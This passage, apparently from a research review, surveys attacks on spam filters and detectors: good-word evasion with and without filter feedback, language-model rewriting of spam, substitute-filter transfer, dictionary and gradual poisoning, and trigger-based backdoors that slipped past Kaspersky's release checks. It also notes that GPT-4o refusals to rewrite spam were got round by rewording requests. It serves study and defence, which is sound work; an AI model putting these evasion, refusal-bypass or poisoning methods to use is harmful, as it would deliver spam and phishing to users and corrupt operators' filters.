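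The operator could limit the damage by reversing decisions only for messages that score close to the threshold. If 2% of mail falls in that range, this changes 0.4% of all decisions. The spammer can still average out the noise, and can also send borderline messages in bulk, since some will now get through by chance. The operator could also make the random choice once for each message, so that identical copies always get the same result. The spammer then has to vary an unimportant word between copies, but a message that gets through by luck will get through in every mailbox.

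False reports to the sender don't make the filter less accurate, but they don't fool a spammer who can check the receiving mailbox. To mislead that spammer, the filter has to add noise to its delivery decisions.

Vorobeychik and Li studied a more careful kind of randomness, in which the operator trains two filters and picks one at random for each message. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of mail and the operator uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share

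Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

of decisions. Two filters that are each wrong about 2% of mail can disagree on at most 4%, so even an even split leaves the attacker's copy wrong on no more than 2%. Using less accurate filters would confuse the attacker more, but it would also let through more spam. In tests on Enron email, randomising made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the operator used more training data and the two filters became more alike.

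Vorobeychik and Li found that whether to randomise depends on the kind of attack. Against a targeted attack, in which the attacker carefully prepares a single message, an even split is best, although with Δ = 4% the attack still succeeds 98% of the time. Against indiscriminate attacks, the operator should usually just use the more accurate filter. They put spear phishing (deceptive mail written for a particular victim) closer to the targeted kind and spam closer to the indiscriminate kind, so the theory gives little support to random decisions against ordinary spam.

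### Which side moves first

Lowd and Meek left open how well their attack would work against a filter that retrains often, asking, "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?" A spammer who can send 1,000 queries a day needs two weeks to send 14,000. A filter that retrains weekly changes twice during that time, though some of its earlier answers will remain valid because most weights change only a little.

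Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied the effect of speed more generally. Strategic classification is the theory of people who change their behaviour to suit a classifier. Most of its models assume that the operator commits to a rule and everyone else immediately responds optimally. Game theorists call the operator the leader and the others followers.

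Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and found that their relative speed determines which side leads and which follows. The faster side has time to respond fully between two moves of the slower side, so the slower side in effect leads. In their running example of a spam filter, if the filter stays the same for many months, spammers should write whatever gets past it now. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their mail once a week, the spammers have to consider how it will react to the new mail.

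The amount of spam delivered can depend heavily on which side adapts faster. Suppose spam comes in two kinds, A and B. A filter tuned to A delivers 10% of A and 60% of B, and a filter tuned to B delivers 60% of A and 10% of B. If spammers switch once a week and the filter catches up within a day, it delivers 60% of spam for one day and 10% for six, or 17% on average. If the filter changes once a week and the spammers catch up within a day, it delivers 10% for one day and 60% for six, or 53% on average.

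In this example, one side's loss is the other's gain, and Zrnic and colleagues note that following is never worse in such games. Real filtering is different because the operator also wants to deliver legitimate mail. The researchers therefore examined two standard methods, linear and logistic regression, and found that both sides did at least as well when the operator followed. The logistic model resembles spam filtering because only senders of the unwanted class alter their features.

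The linear model shows why the manipulators can benefit as well. If they can shift their features by up to two units and the true weights have a total length of one, they use the full two units when the operator leads, and gain 0.40. When they lead, they shift by only one unit, because the operator's next model would rely less on features that they had distorted more. Their gain rises to 0.50, and the operator's avoidable loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

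Spammers probably won't show this restraint. The model treats them as a single group, but a spammer who pads a message heavily gets the full benefit now and shares the later loss with the others. The model also assumes that spammers can see the current filter, which feedback suppression is supposed to prevent, and that they adapt at a fixed pace the operator can measure. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledged that the two sides might compete over speed. If a campaign can change every hour, an operator has to retrain more often than that to follow.

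Poisoning is a more serious problem for the argument. In the model, the filter is trained and judged on the same mail, and the labels are correct. A spammer who poisons the filter sends one batch to change what it learns and a different batch to make money. Fast retraining may then adapt the filter well to the first batch but not to the second. So the result applies to evasion but not to poisoning.

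### When hiding the rule lowers accuracy

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked whether an operator gains anything by keeping a classifier secret if people try to work it out anyway. In their main example, a bank expects loan applicants to improve their figures just enough to pass, so it sets a higher threshold. Applicants who know the rule can meet that threshold, while those who have to estimate it from other people's results may fall just short.

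They defined the price of opacity as

error when people respond to their estimate of the rule − error when they respond to the actual rule

If this price is positive, hiding the rule makes the classifier less accurate. They showed that if a person's outcome changes, the bank would have accepted them under the published rule and rejects them under the hidden one. Some of these people are qualified, and rejecting them adds an error. The others are unqualified, and rejecting them corrects one. The price is the share of the first group minus the share of the second.

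The price must therefore be positive if the share of people affected is more than twice the classifier's error rate under the published rule. If that error rate is 3%, for example, the bank wrongly accepts at most 3% of applicants. If secrecy changes the outcome for 10% of applicants, at least 7% of all applicants must be qualified people who are now rejected, and the overall error rate rises by at least four percentage points.

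Even a good estimate of the rule may not help much, because people move right up to where they think the boundary is. In a test with artificial data, hiding the rule at first added about 50 percentage points to the error rate. The increase levelled off at about 30 points, although by then the estimates disagreed with the real rule on almost nobody. Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper, with simulated changes by the applicants. There, hiding the rule added about nine points of error when applicants had few examples to learn from and still added about four when each had 4,096.

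Hiding a spam filter's rule affects messages that would be delivered if the sender knew the rule but are blocked when the sender has to guess. It therefore lowers accuracy only if more of these messages are legitimate than spam. Most people don't adjust their wording to suit a filter, so the affected messages are probably mostly spam, and hiding the rule probably raises accuracy. It did so in some of Ghalme and colleagues' experiments. Newsletters and other legitimate bulk mail are the most likely exception, since their senders do try to satisfy filters.

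The benefit is also likely to be smaller than the loan results suggest. An applicant who falls just short loses the loan, but a spammer can try again or add a few more good words than the estimate requires.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reached a more negative conclusion about secrecy when the operator keeps updating the rule. People in their model can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or k, depending on the setting. γ measures how slowly people discount old rules, and k is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the next newer one, the first factor is ten.

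For spam, much of this penalty doesn't depend on secrecy. Shao and colleagues compared it with a case where people who know they can't pass leave their features unchanged, so the operator sees their real features. They found that dropping this assumption alone could multiply the mistakes by about k, even with a public rule. Spammers have little reason to send an undisguised message just because no disguise would work. The people in the model also see every past rule in full, while a spammer usually sees only scattered decisions.

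## Laboratory attacks with and without answers from the filter

In 2004 Graham-Cumming attacked a copy of POPFile trained on his own mail, first without feedback and then with it. In the first attack he padded a short spam message with random words, and the filter delivered only 0.04% of the copies. In the second he also put a web beacon in each message, a remote image whose loading shows the sender that the message has reached someone. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its random words. After 10,000 messages to a single mailbox, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter.

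He probably learned very little from most of those 10,000 answers. If the delivery rate was the same as in the passive test, only about four messages got through. Each answer would then have carried about 0.005 bits of information on average, and all 10,000 about 51 bits. Lowd and Meek saw the same weakness in the method, which depends on finding by chance a group of words good enough to get the whole message through.

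The words, which included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", were also of little use against anyone else. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a 2004 discussion on a mailing list for Python programmers, guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. A spammer with a million targets, each with a personal filter, would need ten billion test messages. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu thought the method impractical against one user but possibly useful against a large group that shares a filter.

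Graham-Cumming's remedy was to disable remote images, which stops the beacon from loading. But in the same discussion, he reported that he had also found good words without any feedback, by looking at uncommon words near his email address in public text. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. This worked less well than the beacons but required no test messages.

### Common words and unrealistic test mail

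Wittel and Wu tested guessing on two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, using 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They took one short advertisement for a spyware remover, added between 10 and 400 words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave that label to 978 of the 1,000 versions with 100 random dictionary words. With 100 common English words, it classified 943 as legitimate. Training it on the original advertisement reduced that number to 735, but with 200 common words all 1,000 versions still passed as legitimate.

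People who worked with SpamBayes doubted the result. In a mailing-list thread called *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Pitt (2004) objected that the advertisement had lost nearly all its headers, which a filter normally uses as evidence. Pitt also suspected that public legitimate mail contained more common words than one person's mail would. Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in a personal filter and found that some were very spammy and few were more than slightly good. Meyer (2004) pointed out that Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list by hand, and had mixed mail from different collections. (A filter trained on such a mixture can learn to recognise the collection instead of the spam.)

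Meyer then repeated the test with the same advertisement, once with public mail and once with personal mail. The table shows how many messages in each thousand SpamBayes classified as legitimate.

| Common words added | Original test | Rerun with public mail | Rerun with personal mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

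With personal mail, Meyer tested seven padding lengths and three ways of training the filter, and none of the 21,000 padded messages passed as legitimate. The padding did make SpamBayes classify more messages as "unsure", including 903 of 1,000 when it was 300 words long and the filter was trained by the method used in the table.

Guessing worked against the filter trained on public mail but failed against the one trained on a single person's mail. A provider's shared filter lies somewhere between the two, and neither test shows which it is closer to.

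### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, holding out 10,000 of them to tune the settings. They tested both filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. The filters used almost 290,000 features, including some from the headers.

Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%. No provider could accept that rate, but they thought some of the false positives came from users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to attack. A provider that tolerates far fewer false positives would probably be even more vulnerable.

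To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored one point above the threshold. Adding good words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The strongest good word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. One word could therefore move a typical blocked spam message almost two thirds of the way to the maximum entropy filter's threshold, even though that filter was more accurate and missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

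Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are simply frequent in English did help, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words that are common in public text and rare in spam, which Lowd and Meek found by comparing four bodies of text with a public archive of spam from April 2004. These are their estimates of how many such words would get half the blocked spam through:

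| Source of the public text | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| USENET discussions, 1992 | 257 | 149 |

The best source of words against one filter was the worst against the other. A spammer who needs only 112 or 149 words has therefore been lucky or knows something about the filter. A spammer who knows nothing about it would do best with spoken English, which takes at most 256 words against either filter. A few test messages would be enough to show which list works better, so even a few leaked answers would be of some use to the spammer.

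The best list against naive Bayes came from Reuters articles that were already 17 years old. Good words of this kind evidently keep working for many years, however often the filter retrains, until spammers start using them.

### How a pair of messages reveals good words

The active attack begins much like the method in Lowd and Meek's proof about linear filters. The spammer changes a delivered message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and usually lie close to the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds other words to the blocked version, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word.

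This doesn't show which good words are best. In the four-word filter, either "agenda" (−1.0) or "thanks" (−0.8) is enough to bring a message scoring 2.1 below the threshold of 2. Adding a spammy word with a weight of +0.8 raises the message's score to 2.9. Now "agenda" still gets it through, at 1.9, but "thanks" leaves it blocked, at 2.1. In the attack that needed more queries, Lowd and Meek used spammy words in this way to rank the good ones.

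They ran both versions 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table compares the results with the best passive lists.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

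Feedback from the filter reduced the padding to about a quarter against naive Bayes and to a seventeenth against maximum entropy. Most of this reduction came from the early queries. Against naive Bayes, the attack with fewer queries saved one word of padding per 58 queries, while the additional queries in the longer attack saved one per 2,000. Against maximum entropy, the figures were one per 33 and one per 5,900. The averages include some unlucky runs, and the shorter attack found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 queries more than 60% of the time.

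The operator can make attacks harder without hiding the filter's decisions. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that kept its weights closer to zero, and each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that moving the weights even closer to zero would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

### What the queries are worth

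Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries a reasonable price for getting 10 million messages past a filter, since the queries add only 1% to the mailing. For a filter that guards 1,000 accounts, they thought that even 10,000 might be too expensive. Their own results can be put into the same terms. Suppose that a spammer attacks a naive Bayes filter and then sends one message to every account:

| | 10 million accounts | 1,000 accounts |
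|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attack: queries per 100 real messages | 0.03 | 308 |
| Expensive attack: queries per 100 real messages | 0.6 | 6,198 |
| Mailings needed to bring the cheaper attack down to 1% | 1 | about 308 |
| Mailings needed to bring the expensive attack down to 1% | 1 | about 6,200 |

At one mailing a day, the spammer would have to keep using the same words against the small filter for ten months to break even on the less demanding attack, and for 17 years on the more demanding one. The filter would have changed long before then. A small organisation with its own filter was therefore well protected against this kind of attack simply because it was small.

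A large provider had no such protection. Even if it had hidden nine in ten of its filter's answers, the attack that needed fewer messages would have added just 0.3% to a mailing of 10 million. Without any answers, the spammer would have needed 112 to 257 words instead of 59, which would have made the message longer but added little to the cost of sending it.

Lowd and Meek considered whether a filter could look for lists of unrelated words. They thought a spammer could easily disguise such a list by finding real paragraphs that contain many good words, or by using a language model to generate sentences containing those words.

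Real passages worked well without feedback. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a 2005 test in which Webb and colleagues combined spam with portions of legitimate messages. The accuracy of four filters fell from as high as 98% on ordinary mail to between 50% and 75%. Jorgensen and colleagues split each message into parts and blocked it if any part looked like spam, so that good words in one part couldn't offset a sales pitch in another. In their experiments, this method resisted attacks better than ordinary filters, and it works whether the spammer guessed the words or found them by testing. But it depends on the sales pitch still looking like spam, and a language model can now rewrite the pitch.

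### Rewriting by language models

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 rephrase each of a set of old spam messages once, without feedback, to make it less aggressive. They used only messages that SpamAssassin had blocked in their original form. SpamAssassin delivered 9.4% of the rewritten versions when the messages kept their full headers and 73.7% when they kept only a few basic ones. Replacing individual spammy words with milder ones got at most 0.4% through.

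The 73.7% has the same weakness as Wittel and Wu's result. Without full headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the original spam, and the 73.7% comes from just 137 of the few messages it still caught. The 9.4% is a better guide to a filter that receives the whole message, although the spam was almost 20 years old and SpamAssassin ran with its default settings. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message, so 10,000 different versions for a mailing to 10 million people would have cost about $17.

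Refusals by the language model were a minor obstacle. GPT-3.5 rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the requests. The newer GPT-4o rejected almost 95% of the same requests, but other researchers have since used it to rewrite spam by wording their requests differently.

*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested rephrased phishing mail on commercial filters. Gmail's filter caught 98% of the original messages, 93% after a plain rewrite and little more than 80% after a rewrite guided by examples. This drop was much smaller than the one in Webb's test, but the number of phishing messages delivered still rose about tenfold, from 11 to 117 out of 600. Both the filters and the language models available to spammers have changed since 2024.

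Even a little feedback can also help a language model evade a filter. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as spam classifiers and had the same models rewrite the spam they had caught. After a failed attempt, the rewriting model received feedback that the classifier still labelled the message spam, or that the new version had drifted too far from the original, and tried again for up to eight rounds. In one version of the attack, additional models first analysed why the classifier had caught the message and proposed changes.

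On two collections of spam, the new attacks got 25% to 52% of the messages past GPT-4o and 61% to 75% past Llama-3. An older attack, in which a language model followed fixed instructions such as adding typos or swapping synonyms, succeeded at most 1% of the time. Many of the new attacks' successes came in the early rounds, and some came before the attacking model had received any feedback.

These rates are probably higher than real spammers would achieve. Many of the rewrites that beat Llama-3 most often were short fragments of the original, and the models often replaced suspicious links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put the real ones back, which might get the message blocked. The classifiers also used only the text and no information about the sender.

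Even so, eight rounds of answers are far fewer than 3,083 queries. Lowd and Meek's word list can disguise many messages, while a rewrite disguises only one, but a campaign needs only one. For the filter with 1,000 accounts, eight queries add 0.8% to a single mailing, which is below the 1% that Lowd and Meek considered reasonable. If the laboratory results carry over to real filters, a small filter's size no longer protects it. Sultana and colleagues paid only 1.5 to 7 cents per message for rewriting with GPT-4o.

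### Practising on a substitute filter

A spammer who gets no answers from the target can still query another filter and hope that the two make similar mistakes.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, measured how much of an attack survives the move. They used one neural network filter, of a type called an LSTM, to score individual words, and then altered the words it considered most spammy. They tried the altered messages on that filter and on five others. The table shows the share of 3,247 spam messages that four of the filters delivered. (The paper's own tables count delivered spam as false positives.)

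| Filter | No attack | Spammy words made unrecognisable | Spammy words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, the source of the scores | 1% | 93% | 72% |
| LSTM with an attention layer | 1% | 49% | 40% |
| Dense network | 1% | 39% | 42% |
| Convolutional network | 1% | 23% | 46% |

The attack kept between a quarter and two thirds of its effect on filters that had given no answers. The conditions favoured the attacker, because all the filters had learned from the same collection of mail and the substitute returned a spam score for each word instead of a yes or no. Deleting the spammiest words would also ruin many sales pitches. However, a spammer can query a private substitute as often as necessary without alerting the target. Hotoğlu and colleagues considered another of their methods, which queries the filter again for every word of every message, impractical against a real target because the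 attacker has limited access and wants to avoid notice.

Rewritten messages lost much less. Sultana and colleagues took the rewrites that had beaten GPT-4o or Llama-3 in the version with the additional models and tried them on a classifier that had played no part in the attack. Between 82% and 99% got past it. If messages the attack had failed to disguise are also counted as failures, 44% to 61% of the spam got past this classifier, compared with 47% to 64% for the models that had supplied the answers. The unseen classifier was not a difficult target, however, since it missed about 10% of the unaltered text-message spam. Practising on a strong model to beat a weaker one may be much easier than the reverse.

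How well a substitute works also depends on how the target was built. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that a message made to fool one text classifier may not fool another, mainly because the two split text into different pieces before analysing it. They tested three phone apps, three online services and a set of downloadable models, and found all of them vulnerable to altered text messages. The alterations included invisible characters and lookalike letters from other alphabets, both of which survived delivery in the team's tests on real phones.

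Salman and colleagues then combined models that split text differently and blocked any message that at least one model classified as spam. This made the system much harder to fool but also increased false positives. They also found that training a model on altered messages protected it well against similar alterations but much less against a different kind, such as lookalike letters. An operator who quickly retrains on recent alterations may therefore still be vulnerable to a new kind.

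The gap between active and passive attacks has narrowed for filters that judge only the text. In 2005, a spammer without answers from the filter needed roughly two to seventeen times as much padding as one with them. Twenty years later, a spammer with a good substitute filter can do almost as well as one who queries the target, and a single rewrite without feedback sometimes works. But a gap remains, as the drop from 93% to as little as 23% in Hotoğlu and colleagues' test shows.

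The gap between attacks with and without the filter's answers is probably wider for a large provider's filter, which also considers the sender's reputation and what other recipients have reported. Spammers can't reproduce that information on their own, so answers from the real filter should still be valuable, though none of these experiments measured how valuable.

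## Laboratory poisoning of filters that retrain periodically

An attacker can poison a filter without seeing its decisions, as long as the attacker's mail gets into the training set. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues measured how much mail that takes. They assumed that an organisation trains SpamBayes on everyone's mail every week or so. They also limited the attacker in two ways. The attacker could write the text of the attack messages but not their headers, and all the messages entered the training set correctly labelled as spam.

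### Whole dictionaries in the training mail

Their first attack worked like the one with "agenda" and "thanks" on the four-word filter, but each attack message contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. Adding 101 messages, each with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussions, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues thought that most users would then gain nothing from the filter.

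An earlier, milder form of poisoning consisted of adding common English words to spam. Graham-Cumming reports that Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried this in two tests in 2004. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

The dictionary attack needs so few messages because rare words are as easy to shift in SpamBayes as in other word-counting filters. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Apart from a small correction for words it has seldom seen, the score is

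share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A technical term found in 20 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of the 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.09, which the 101 attack messages raise to 0.83. A common word found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages only moves from 0.33 to 0.35. The common words do little to offset the damage, because SpamBayes classifies a message using only the words with the most extreme scores, up to 150 of them.

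A longer retraining interval would hardly have helped, because a spammer can easily send a few hundred messages. If the organisation receives 10,000 messages a week and trains each version of the filter only on mail received since the previous version, the attacker needs 101 messages with weekly retraining and about 430 with monthly retraining.

Checking the size of messages would have helped much more. At 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail, so each was about 300 times as long as an ordinary message. If the operator had excluded messages that long, the attacker would have had to spread the same words over more than 30,000 messages of normal length, three times the organisation's weekly mail. Nelson later found that a list of 25,000 Usenet words also made the filter unusable at 1% of the training set, but the words in that attack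 would still fill almost 9,000 normal messages. A size check takes almost no time, so it works just as well with hourly retraining.

Nelson and colleagues accepted that attackers could adapt to such checks, and someone who knows the victim's trade could use a much shorter list. Nelson's thesis reproduces four real emails that resemble these attacks. None advertises anything, and three are full of rare words, though nobody knows what their senders intended.

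### Blocking one chosen message

In the second attack, the attacker tries to make the filter block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words that the message is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, using a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack messages (the paper gives this as 16% of the training mail, but it is 6% of 5,000), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its classification 60% of the time. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

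A longer retraining interval gives some protection here, because the attack works only if the filter retrains after the attack messages arrive and before the bid does. If the attacker learns three days ahead what the bid will contain, the chance that the filter retrains in time is 43% with weekly retraining and 10% with monthly retraining. An attacker who knows months ahead can start earlier.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

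Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains two small filters, one with the message and one without, and compares how well they classify a separate set of labelled mail. If the message makes the results clearly worse, the operator leaves it out of the training set.

In the experiment, the small filters learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the researchers averaged the results of five trials. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. The test was small, and a dictionary spread over many normal-sized messages would probably be harder to detect, since each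 message would do less damage.

RONI needs no waiting period, because the operator can test a message as soon as it arrives. But it couldn't distinguish the messages in the targeted attack from ordinary spam. Those messages make the filter misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the test mail may contain nothing like it.

The second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if its total score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the messages may still rank in the same order even though their scores have changed. Nelson and colleagues therefore trained the filter on half of the training mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds.

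With the new thresholds, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. However, it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the poison made up only 1% of the training mail, so users would have had to sort out most of the spam themselves.

### Hundreds of thousands of one-word messages

Words that the attacker leaves out of a dictionary attack become slightly less suspicious, because the training set now contains more spam without them. In 2006, Graham-Cumming tried to exploit this effect alone by filling the filter's records with so many different spam words that each real spam word would seem rare and spam would get through.

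He used the train-on-everything filter mentioned earlier, which learned from its own classifications. He tested it on 6,658 legitimate messages and 3,417 spam messages from his own mailbox, and mixed in messages he had made. Each added message had a real spam header, which ensured that the filter would classify it as spam, and a body of one random eight-letter word. Over 11 runs, he increased the number of added messages from zero to 100 for every real spam message.

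In the largest run, 341,700 one-word messages reduced the share of spam the filter caught from 99.80% to under 97%. These messages made up 97% of all the mail, and the attacker had to send about 3,400 of them for every spam message that got through. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, though he thought it could be more efficient against filters that count words instead of messages, because each attack message could then contain many random words.

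If this filter had retrained weekly, the poison would have made up the same 97% of its training mail. The operator would have had several days to notice 35 times the usual amount of mail, but an automatic alarm could detect that within hours. Graham-Cumming suggested deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records or no longer training it on every message, and neither remedy requires a long retraining interval.

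### Gradual poisoning over several weeks

The SpamBayes attacks needed only one retraining, but the "Boiling Frog" attack described in Nelson's thesis spreads the poisoning over many. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had also studied this attack in *ANTIDOTE* (2009). They targeted a detector of sudden traffic surges on Abilene, an American research network. Such surges include denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with data.

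The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in normal traffic. It raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic didn't fit these patterns. Each week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged. The attacker sent extra traffic along the route of a planned attack so that the detector would treat large swings there as normal.

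Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. One week of poisoning that added 10% to the average traffic on the affected links raised this to 28%, although the attacker could observe only one link. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%. To make the detector miss half of the attacks after one week, an attacker had to add about 18% to the traffic.

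Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual version on simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern. They couldn't use the six months of real data because it changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. The table shows how many attacks the detector missed at different rates of poisoning. The last column assumes that the weekly increases compound.

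| Weekly increase in traffic | Attacks missed | Total increase by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | over 70% after 3 weeks | 52% |
| 5% | 50% after 3 weeks | 16% |
| 2% | over 50% after 10 weeks | 22% |
| 1% | a similar level after many weeks | – |

The attacker needed to increase traffic by a total of roughly 16% to 22% to make the detector miss about half of the attacks, whether this took one week, three or ten. Spreading the increase over more weeks therefore saved little or no traffic, but it made each week's change smaller. At the three slower rates, the detector flagged only about 5% of the extra traffic. At the 15% rate, it flagged much more in the first weeks, but after a month it had learned from so much of the extra traffic that it flagged no more than at the slower rates.

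Rubinstein and colleagues pointed out that their attacks do not depend on weekly retraining. Monthly retraining would stretch the three-step attack to three months, but the real traffic suggests that a month-old model would often be poor.

Changing how the detector learns gave better results. The alternative detector, also called ANTIDOTE, measures variation using medians, which a minority of extreme values can't shift far, and sets its alarm threshold in a similar way. On clean traffic it performed almost as well as the original. After one week of poisoning, it missed about half as many attacks as the original did.

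With the same weekly retraining, ANTIDOTE also resisted gradual poisoning. At weekly increases of 1% and 2%, it still missed less than 20% of attacks after ten weeks. At 5% and 15%, the attacker's success peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because the detector rejected more of the extra traffic as it grew.

### A filter that holds suspicious mail

Kaspersky delays suspicious mail rather than filter retraining. Its DeepQuarantine model, a neural network, picks out these messages and holds them while the company updates its spam filters. Meanwhile, experts and automated services examine the headers of held messages, along with spam arriving elsewhere, and write new detection rules. The system then scans each held message again, blocking it if a new rule matches and delivering it otherwise.

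Quarantining suspicious messages reduces the harm from a long adaptation delay, since the first messages of a campaign can still be in quarantine when the rule against them is ready. It also delays legitimate mail that the model wrongly flags, so the model has to be very accurate.

DeepQuarantine uses only technical information: the order of the headers, the message's identifier and the name of the mail program. It learns from the headers of customers' mail, as labelled by Kaspersky's main spam engine. Securelist describes an attack in which Kaspersky's own researchers imagined someone who wanted a rival company's mail to be quarantined. The poison consisted of messages that the main engine was certain to label as spam, with headers resembling the rival's.

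The researchers poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training messages. In the first experiment, the model strongly tended to hold the rival's real mail once the poisoned share exceeded 5%. With 100 million training messages, that would take more than five million poisoned ones, and Kaspersky expected to detect that many through its monitoring.

The second experiment used a trigger, a feature that causes the wrong behaviour only when it is present. Some mail programs include the time of sending in a message's identifier, so the researchers gave the poisoned headers the date the new model would go into service. With this trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the training set was enough to make the model classify the rival's mail as suspicious on that day. In a training set of 100 million messages, that is 100,000, a fiftieth of the earlier number.

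A comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about language models, suggests that triggers need so little poison because clean training data can't counteract a rare trigger it doesn't contain. It does counteract a broad change in behaviour. The post describes a broad attack whose success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Earlier research with a rare trigger phrase found that the absolute number mattered.

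SpamBayes has the same weakness. If a word appears in no legitimate training message, its score depends only on how many spam messages contain it. With typical settings for the filter's rare-word correction, ten spam messages containing the word give it a score of about 0.95, whether the training set has 10,000 messages or a million. Training on a longer period of mail therefore dilutes an attack that shifts the filter broadly, but not one that relies on a rare trigger word.

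### How the release checks failed

Kaspersky's researchers first measured the poisoned models' precision (the share of spam verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of all spam that the model finds). Neither changed noticeably in any of the experiments, so the poisoned models would have passed a check based on these two standard measures.

The test data probably contributed to this. The researchers had poisoned it to the same degree as the training data, because an attacker's messages would enter both. A model that had learned to treat the fake headers as spam was therefore scored as correct when it did so. Mistakes on the rival's real mail hardly affected the results, since one company sends only a tiny part of all mail.

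Other common checks also have weaknesses. A curated test set goes out of date as mail changes. An operator can limit how much training data comes from any one source, but an attacker can send from many hijacked computers. On large samples, standard statistical tests for a difference between two models found significant differences even between two clean models. On smaller samples they often found no difference, because the sample might not include any of the rival's mail.

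The researchers therefore developed their own check, based on the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match those in another. If a new model raises the score of 1% of legitimate mail from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.008. The researchers compared models trained on clean data from different periods to find out how large a distance is normal. They then looked for larger distances between the old and new models' scores for legitimate mail.

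This check flagged most of the poisoned models and none of the clean ones. It missed the poisoned model in the third experiment, in which the researchers dated the trigger a year after the release. None of the test mail carried that date, so the model scored it as a clean one would. A trial on live mail would have missed the trigger for the same reason. The researchers recommended searching the training data for possible triggers. Changing the dates in test messages might also have exposed this trigger, but only if the operator already suspected that dates mattered.

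### Recent work on filters that keep learning

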